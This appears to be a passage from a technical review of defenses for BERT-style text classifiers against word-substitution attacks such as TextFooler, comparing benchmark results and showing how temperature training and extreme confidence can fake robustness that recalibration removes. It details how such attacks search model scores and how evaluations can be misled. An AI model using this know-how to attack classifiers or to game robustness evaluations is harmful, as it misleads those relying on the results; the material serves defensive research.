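T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

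H(p) is the entropy of the model's confidences. With two classes it cannot exceed 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ still beats TTSO in all 24 classification results with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by up to 4 points. That is too consistent to be chance, but a temperature change of at most 3.5% is a weak explanation for it. The two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way.

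### Five steps instead of thirty

The training settings account for some of the weak results for PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT. Wang and Lin used what they describe as the TextDefender library's defaults: five ascent steps of length 0.03, a random start of size 0.05 and a cap of 1 on the shift. The shift could then reach at most

0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20

so the cap never had any effect. FreeLB with a cap it cannot reach is the same algorithm as FreeLB++ with the same number of steps, which makes this in effect a test of FreeLB++ with five steps. Thirty steps of the same length could have reached 0.95.

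Xu and colleagues found that extra steps made FreeLB++ more robust on SST-2, so they would probably have helped in the 2025 benchmark too. The gain might have been small, since the 30-step version improved BERT by only 2.6 points on MR in the SemRoDe paper. Short training and short texts both put FreeLB at a disadvantage in this benchmark, and no one has yet varied the two separately.

### The PURE comparison

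*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested more of TextDefender's original defenses on six classification datasets with BERT. It has the same first author as the 2025 benchmark. On MRPC, the results for undefended BERT, PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT are identical in both papers, so they count as one experiment.

Their defense, PURE, changes the end of the classifier. It takes the table X of final-layer vectors for one text, finds the direction v₁ that accounts for most of their size, and removes that direction from every vector:

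X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

The module then combines the remaining vectors into a single vector for the whole text. Wang and colleagues argue that frequent words align with the dominant direction, which gives attackers a predictable target.

The table covers SST-2 and SUBJ, a set of subjective and objective sentences. The AdvFooler defense adds random noise to the network's internal vectors at test time.

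| Defense | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | SUBJ, clean | SUBJ, TextFooler | SUBJ, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 97.4 | 25.3 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 91.2 | 12.6 | 36.6 | 97.2 | 46.9 | 77.4 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 10.8 | 36.6 | 97.5 | 44.4 | 77.0 |
| InfoBERT | 91.9 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 97.4 | 35.7 | 72.3 |
| TA-VAT | 90.5 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 97.1 | 50.3 | 78.5 |
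| DNE | 86.7 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 95.8 | 48.5 | 59.5 |
| SAFER | 91.8 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 97.3 | 32.9 | 68.1 |
| Flooding-X | 91.8 | 4.1 | 27.6 | 97.2 | 24.2 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.3 | 18.1 | 42.4 | 97.5 | 38.6 | 71.8 |
| AdvFooler | 90.6 | 11.6 | 39.1 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 70.2 |
| PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 96.8 | 67.9 | 80.1 |

Under TextFooler, the four embedding-space methods gain 2 to 6 points on SST-2 but 10 to 25 on SUBJ. Both datasets consist of single sentences, so length alone doesn't determine where these defenses work. More of a sentence's words probably indicate whether it expresses an opinion (the SUBJ label) than whether that opinion is favorable (the SST-2 label). This would fit the explanation that the defenses help when the evidence for a label is spread across many words.

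The SST-2 results also give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. Both 2025 papers tested BERT on the complete SST-2 test set with TextAttack's TextFooler. PGD scored 8.7% in one and 12.6% in the other, FreeLB 8.6% and 10.8%, and Flooding-X 11.6% and 4.1%. Some of these differences may come from different settings, but they are as large as the gaps between most of the older defenses, so the ranking of PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and Flooding-X on SST-2 is not established.

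Part of PURE's lead comes from randomness. Wang and colleagues find v₁ with a fast approximate method that uses random numbers. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler falls from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where undefended BERT scores 2.3%. They suggest that the unpredictable result makes it harder to build an effective attack. Like voting and averaging over random copies, this noise can mislead an attack's search without making the underlying classifier more robust.

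PURE's gains also depend on the model. On SST-2 under TextFooler, it adds 24 points for BERT-base, 10 for RoBERTa-base, and 3 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model built to generate text. Removing three directions instead of one brings Qwen2.5 to 13.2%, still less than half of BERT's score.

Wang and colleagues used only SST-2 to test training on attacked text. They added between one and four altered versions of each training text and measured the performance drop, which is the share of clean accuracy lost under attack. Because they attacked every test text, this equals the attack success rate. The drop averaged 81.7% for ordinary BERT and 58.4% for PURE across TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. Adding altered versions reduced the drop, but the benefit levelled off at three to four per text, and the drop never got as low as PURE's.

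The two papers differ most on the commonsense questions. In Wang and Lin's experiments, undefended RoBERTa answered 71.2% of the SIQA questions correctly, and 58.0% under TextFooler. The best defense, TTSO++, reached 63.0%, barely ahead of TA-VAT at 62.3%. In the PURE paper, undefended BERT fell from 61.5% to 3.7% on the same dataset under the same attack. Both papers cite the same earlier study for their procedure, but the attacker sent an average of 16 queries per question in one and 42 in the other. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa made little difference to the undefended scores on SST-2, so the choice of model probably can't explain the 54-point gap between the undefended scores under attack. The papers may have let the attack change different parts of the question.

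### The record of Flooding-X

Liu and colleagues presented Flooding-X in 2022 as a cheap way to make language models more robust, with an argument that flooding steers training towards a smooth region of the model's parameters. Wang and Lin cite Zhu and Rao, who in 2023 found flooding ineffective against attacks, and they reach the same conclusion. The results under TextFooler since then are less uniform:

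| Paper | Dataset and model | No defense | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | IMDB, BERT | 1.8 | 34.6 |
| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | AG News, BERT | 39.0 | 46.6 |
| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | SST-2, BERT | 21.8 | 32.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | IMDB, word-based CNN | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Wang and Lin | SST-2, BERT | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| Wang and Lin | SST-2, RoBERTa | 7.8 | 5.4 |
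| Wang and colleagues (PURE) | SST-2, BERT | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Wang and colleagues (PURE) | SUBJ, BERT | 25.3 | 24.2 |

In the RMLM experiments, Flooding-X was the strongest of the established defenses on IMDB under BERT-Attack and did about as well as FreeLB++ on SST-2 under TextFooler. In the 2025 papers, it often does worse than no defense at all. It beats PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT in Wang and Lin's results for BERT on SST-2, although they write that it "consistently underperforms".

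One possible explanation is that flooding's measured performance depends heavily on how carefully b is chosen. Flooding has no effect until the training loss falls below b, and both 2025 papers fine-tuned for only four rounds. If b is too low for that schedule, the method hardly differs from ordinary training, but if b is too high, the model stops learning early, which may be why clean accuracy on SST-2 dropped to 89.8% in Wang and Lin's test.

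The attack software also differed. Wang and colleagues ran the RMLM tests with OpenAttack, a library similar to TextAttack. They made the test harder by removing the limits on the number of queries and the number of words changed, yet undefended BERT kept 39.0% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, twice its score in TextDefender. On SST-2 it kept 21.8%, more than three times its score in either 2025 paper. Their TextFooler attack was harsher only on IMDB. These differences are larger than the gains from most defenses.

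### Training time

The main practical argument for the methods that change only the loss is that they train quickly. The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary fine-tuning. The SemRoDe column includes the time spent generating attacked texts.

| Defense | Wang and Lin, RoBERTa, SST-2 | Wang and Lin, RoBERTa, MRPC | Wang and colleagues (PURE), BERT, MRPC | Formento and colleagues, BERT, MR |
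|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.3 | – |
| FreeLB, 5 steps | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | – |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | – | – | – | 12.7 |
| TA-VAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | – |
| InfoBERT | – | – | 3.8 (5 steps) | 14.8 (15 steps) |
| A2T | – | – | – | 9.1 |
| TextFooler augmentation | – | – | – | 2.4 |
| SemRoDe | – | – | – | 3.4 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | – |
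| TTSO and TTSO++ | 1.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| PURE | – | – | 1.2 | – |

Flooding, label smoothing and temperature scaling add at most 30% to training time. FreeLB++ multiplies it by almost 13, less than half of what its 30 passes per update would suggest. A2T takes nine times as long because it repeatedly attacks about a fifth of the training set, while SemRoDe attacks a tenth of it once.

The training-time multiples are only approximate. PGD with five steps needs six passes per update, which fits its multiple of 6.3 on SST-2, but the two 2025 papers give 10.2 and 3.3 on MRPC. FreeLB should need five passes, yet it takes only 2.6 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2, where PGD shows no such saving. Wang and Lin may have run FreeLB with fewer than the five steps they state, in which case it trained on even shorter shifts.

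## Whether the measured robustness survives recalibration

Temperature-based training, which scored highest in Wang and Lin's benchmark, changes the size of a model's raw class scores. Score-based attacks such as TextFooler depend on the confidences computed from those scores. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced this training method in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* and described a problem with measuring its effect. If a model's confidence is always close to 100%, it barely changes when words are replaced, so the attack has little to guide its search and often fails, even though texts that would fool the model still exist.

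Such a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that is right on 89% of texts has an average confidence of about 89%.

### How temperature changes confidence

A classifier converts its raw scores l₁, …, l_C for C classes into confidences with the softmax function. A temperature T divides every score first:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

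Ordinary models use a temperature of T = 1. Dividing all scores by the same positive T doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class stays the same. A temperature well below 1 pushes the confidence in that class towards 100%, and a very high one pushes it towards 1/C for C classes, or 50% with two.

In this invented example, an attacker replaces two words in a positive review:

| Text | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" | Confidence in "positive", T = 1 | T = 0.05 | T = 1,000 |
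|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.881 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.5005 |
| One word replaced | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.769 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5003 |
| Two words replaced | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.018 | 0.49995 |

The second replacement flips the label at every temperature. At T = 1, the attacker can see that the first replacement helped. At T = 0.05, the first two confidences differ only in the eleventh decimal place. Neural networks usually compute with about seven significant digits, so both values round to exactly 1 and the first replacement appears to have no effect.

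With two classes, rounding is probably the main obstacle for TextFooler. Changing the temperature cannot change which of two texts has the higher confidence, so with exact arithmetic a greedy search would take the same path at any temperature. In practice the path changes a lot. Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked the words in each text for an ordinary model and for an overconfident copy that differed only in temperature. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

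### The Rotten Tomatoes experiment

Raina's group ran their main tests on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of single sentences from film reviews that other papers call MR. They used DeBERTa with TextAttack's default settings and averaged the results over three training runs. The figures below are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy after a recalibration check, explained later, that gives the attack usable confidences again.

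| Model | Average confidence on unaltered texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| PGD | 97.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| FreeLB | – | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| ASCC | 97.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary, low temperature added afterwards | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, high temperature added afterwards | 50.00007 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, normalized parameter gradients | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
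| PGD, normalized parameter gradients | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 |

The fifth row is the clearest case because its model is the ordinary one with its scores divided by a small number. It makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model, yet its accuracy under attack is three times as high. Recalibration returns that accuracy to 17.8%.

PGD, FreeLB and ASCC stay within three points of the ordinary model, and recalibration barely changes their results. However, PGD and FreeLB have some real benefit against other attacks. Under PWWS, PGD kept 26.7% accuracy and FreeLB 24.6%, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model.

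The false gain varies by dataset. On AG News, adding a low temperature to the ordinary model raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, the same change raised it from 5.8% to only 16.6%.

### Two kinds of normalization

DDi-AT adapts Danskin's Descent Direction, a training method that Latorre and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2023. Raina and colleagues traced DDi-AT's extreme confidence to the way its update divides the gradient for the model's parameters by the gradient's length. They then added this step to ordinary training and to PGD, and the table shows the results.

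PGD and FreeLB already normalize a different gradient, the one they follow when they search for a harmful shift in the word vectors. That fixes the length of a search step and leaves the size of the model's own update alone. The normalization that causes overconfidence applies to the gradient g_θ for the parameters θ. In its simplest form, with learning rate η, the update becomes

θ ← θ − η · g_θ / ‖g_θ‖

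Normalization likely has this effect because g_θ normally shrinks as the model becomes confident and correct, which slows training. With normalization, the updates stay the same size, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, did not have this effect. Ordinary training with clipping gave an average confidence of 97.0%.

A developer could therefore add a routine-looking line to a training script and measure a robustness gain of 30 or 40 points. The developer would not notice the problem from clean accuracy, which was 88.6% for PGD with normalized parameter gradients and 88.2% without them.

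### The recalibration check

The evaluator first chooses a new temperature using labelled texts that the model has not trained on. The usual choice is the value that makes the correct labels as likely as possible:

T_a = argmin_T Σ_i −log P(c_i | x_i; T)

where c_i is the correct label of text x_i. For the copy with 99.98% confidence, this lowered the average to 90.4%, close to its 89.0% accuracy. The evaluator then attacks the recalibrated copy and gives the resulting texts to the original model. Since temperature never changes a label, a text that fools the copy also fools the original.

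The method can fail on models with very low confidence. In the sixth row of the table, calibration left the average confidence at 50.00004%, so the attacked copy was no better calibrated than before. Raina and colleagues also tried a slower method, which attacks the held-out texts at different temperatures and keeps the temperature that gives the lowest accuracy. This lowered that model's accuracy to 17.8%. An evaluator should check that calibration has produced reasonable confidences before trusting the result.

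Testing a model on texts that fooled another model is not an adequate substitute for recalibrating it. DDi-AT was 52.5% accurate on texts that TextFooler had produced by attacking the ordinary model, only four points below its accuracy under direct attack. After recalibration, its accuracy under attack was 18.4%.

Some of the paper's recalibrated results are unreliable. Recalibration lowers the accuracy of ASCC with normalized parameter gradients from 54.3% to 15.1%, but all the recalibrated figures, including the spread between runs, are identical to those for ordinary ASCC. Two separately trained sets of models would not match that closely. The "normalized" FreeLB and data-augmentation rows in a later table also repeat the figures for the ordinary versions. The evidence for a false gain therefore rests on ordinary training, PGD and DDi-AT, whose recalibrated figures are not duplicates.

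Recalibrating a model requires its raw scores or unrounded confidences. Researchers who test their own models always have these, but an outside attacker may see only rounded values and so be unable to recalibrate. Extreme confidence could then protect a deployed service much as voting does, by hiding information from attackers who depend on scores. It would not help against a label-only attack, because changing the temperature doesn't change the labels.

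### Training at a high temperature

High-temperature training divides the scores by a large T during training and removes the division afterwards. With two classes, a training confidence of 95% requires a lead between the raw scores of

T · ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 T

The lead is 2.9 points at T = 1 and 29 points at T = 10, so training at a high temperature pushes the scores much further apart. If the developer then uses the model at T = 1, a 29-point lead gives a confidence that rounds to exactly 100%. A defense meant to provide real robustness can therefore also produce a false gain.

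On Rotten Tomatoes, Raina and colleagues found that a DeBERTa model trained at T = 200 kept 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler without recalibration and 26.8% with it. The comparison model, trained in the same way at T = 1, kept 18.8% after recalibration. The apparent gain was therefore 37.8 points, of which 8.0, or about a fifth, survived recalibration. Even the surviving gain is imprecise, because the three runs at T = 200 had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Gains under PWWS and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug were 10 and 14 points. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

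Results on other datasets were mixed. These are DeBERTa's accuracies under TextFooler after recalibration, in percent, at the moderate temperatures of 10 or 20:

| Dataset | Task | T = 1 | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | sentiment | 18.8 | 23.2 (T = 10) |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 38.8 | 43.9 (T = 10) |
| CoLA | grammar | 5.4 | 9.2 (T = 10) |
| QNLI | question answering | 20.7 | 18.9 (T = 10) |
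| Tweets | emotion | 6.5 | 6.4 (T = 20) |
| AG News | news topic | 29.5 | 23.5 (T = 20) |

On AG News, the higher temperature made the model six points less robust. When the model was trained on roughly a tenth of the data, the same temperature raised accuracy under attack from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina's group does not explain this difference. At T = 50, accuracy under attack rose to 23.5% on QNLI but fell to 31.9% on MRPC. A developer therefore has to choose the temperature separately for each dataset.

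They also present high-temperature training as a useful addition to adversarial training. Under TextFooler, PGD with T = 200 kept 24.6% and FreeLB with T = 200 kept 25.2%, both better than PGD or FreeLB alone. But high temperature by itself kept 26.8%, so combining the methods showed no added protection against this attack.

The paper's tentative explanation is that when scores are widely separated, an attacker must cause a larger change to flip the label. That cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying all of a finished model's scores by 200 would separate them just as widely without making any text harder to attack. High-temperature training must also change how the scores respond to replaced words, which the paper does not measure.

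### Temperature-based training in the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin trained at T = 10, and the main text of their paper describes no recalibration before the attacks. They cite the warning about false robustness but treat temperature-based training as a remedy because it softens the model's predictions. It does so during training, but once the division by 10 is removed, the model is likely to be more confident than an ordinary one. This is why the method's inventors recalibrated it before reporting a gain.

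Both papers used the same film-review sentences and trained models at T = 10, so their gains under TextFooler can be set side by side. The figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Gain in Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | Gain in Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.9 | 31.3 |
| RoBERTa | 5.0 | 35.7 |
| DeBERTa | 4.4 | 37.9 |

The larger gains are close in size to the 38-point apparent gain at T = 200, so part of the benchmark's lead for temperature-based training may disappear after recalibration. We cannot tell how much from this comparison, because the experiments used different training schedules and undefended BERT kept 21.0% accuracy in one and 3.9% in the other. If Wang and Lin kept the division by 10 when they ran the attacks, the confidences would have been normal and this doubt would largely disappear. Their code is public, so another group could settle the question by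 recalibrating the models and repeating the attacks.

The same doubt applies to the comparison between TTSO and its variant TTSO++. A small, consistent advantage could come from stronger protection or from scores that are slightly less informative to the attacker.

Research on images does little to settle whether the measured robustness is real. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that high training temperatures make image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks that aim for any wrong label. But extreme confidence also disrupts these attacks, because the gradients of the confidence almost vanish. The reported robustness could therefore be real or only apparent.

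Label smoothing, another of the benchmark's better methods on film reviews, lowers confidence instead. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that smoothing can hide useful gradients in image classifiers and inflate estimates of their robustness. This is a weaker reason to doubt the text results, because TextFooler doesn't use gradients and smoothing with a target of 90% leaves plenty of room for visible changes in confidence.

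### FreeLB++, RanMASK and SAFER

Nobody appears to have published a recalibration check on FreeLB++, RanMASK or SAFER. The closest evidence for FreeLB++ is FreeLB's 19.5% on Rotten Tomatoes, which recalibration did not change. Raina and colleagues used the same FreeLB settings as the 2025 benchmark, so their model was in effect FreeLB++ with five steps instead of 30. It gained less than two points over the ordinary model, so there was almost no gain for recalibration to remove.

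AG News would be a better test. In the same paper, FreeLB raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler there from 31.6% to 44.1%, and PGD raised it to 45.9%, but neither result was measured again after recalibration. The same is true of the gains of 22 to 32 points that four research groups found for FreeLB++ on AG News. Agreement between the groups doesn't make up for this, since a model with extreme confidence would look robust in every group's tests. However, there is no particular reason to suspect FreeLB++. Its published update does not normalize the parameter gradient, and that normalization is the one training detail known to cause extreme confidence in text classifiers. Li and colleagues' results cannot show whether the gains survive recalibration, because none of the four metrics they chose for TextDefender measures confidence.

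For SAFER and RanMASK, TextDefender's rule of averaging raw scores removes one obstacle, the vote, but the resulting confidences may still be unreasonable. This problem doesn't affect certified accuracy, such as the figures Ye and colleagues report for SAFER, because certified accuracy doesn't depend on an attack's search.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the noise-based defense AdvFooler. It also described the underlying problem a year before the Rotten Tomatoes experiment, noting that a defender could stop every score-based attack by always returning the same number. To show that AdvFooler's scores were still informative, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of texts with similar confidence. On AG News it was 2.3%,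 compared with 3.9% for ordinary BERT. They did not report this measure for RanMASK, SAFER or FreeLB.

Two other tests covered some of these defenses. The gradient-based attack HotFlip left FreeLB with 51.1% accuracy on AG News and undefended BERT with 37.7%. Since HotFlip also works poorly when gradients vanish, this isn't independent evidence that the gain is real. In the other test, RanMASK kept 85.3% accuracy on texts that HotFlip had found by attacking the model without its random masking. The DDi-AT result shows how much such a test can overstate robustness.

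Recalibration also cannot remove random noise, so it needs a separate check. Hoang and colleagues let the attacker repeat queries and average the answers. Under the normal query limit, the attacker ran out of queries, and AdvFooler's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times as many queries, accuracy fell to 41.0%, about four points above undefended BERT. On IMDB under TextBugger, the higher limit lowered accuracy only from 42.4% to 38.6%, against 9.2% for undefended BERT. Noise in the scores thus accounted for most of AdvFooler's gain over undefended BERT on AG News, but little of it on IMDB.

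A label-only attack is a useful second check for models without random components, such as FreeLB++ or a temperature-trained BERT, but it is less conclusive for randomized defenses. Hoang and colleagues also found that AdvFooler's noise raised accuracy under a label-only attack from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, because a text that fooled the model once often failed to do so again. In their 2026 label-only comparison, Guo and colleagues gave TextFooler and TextBugger full access to confidence scores, but they tested only undefended models, so their results don't settle the question for any of these defenses.
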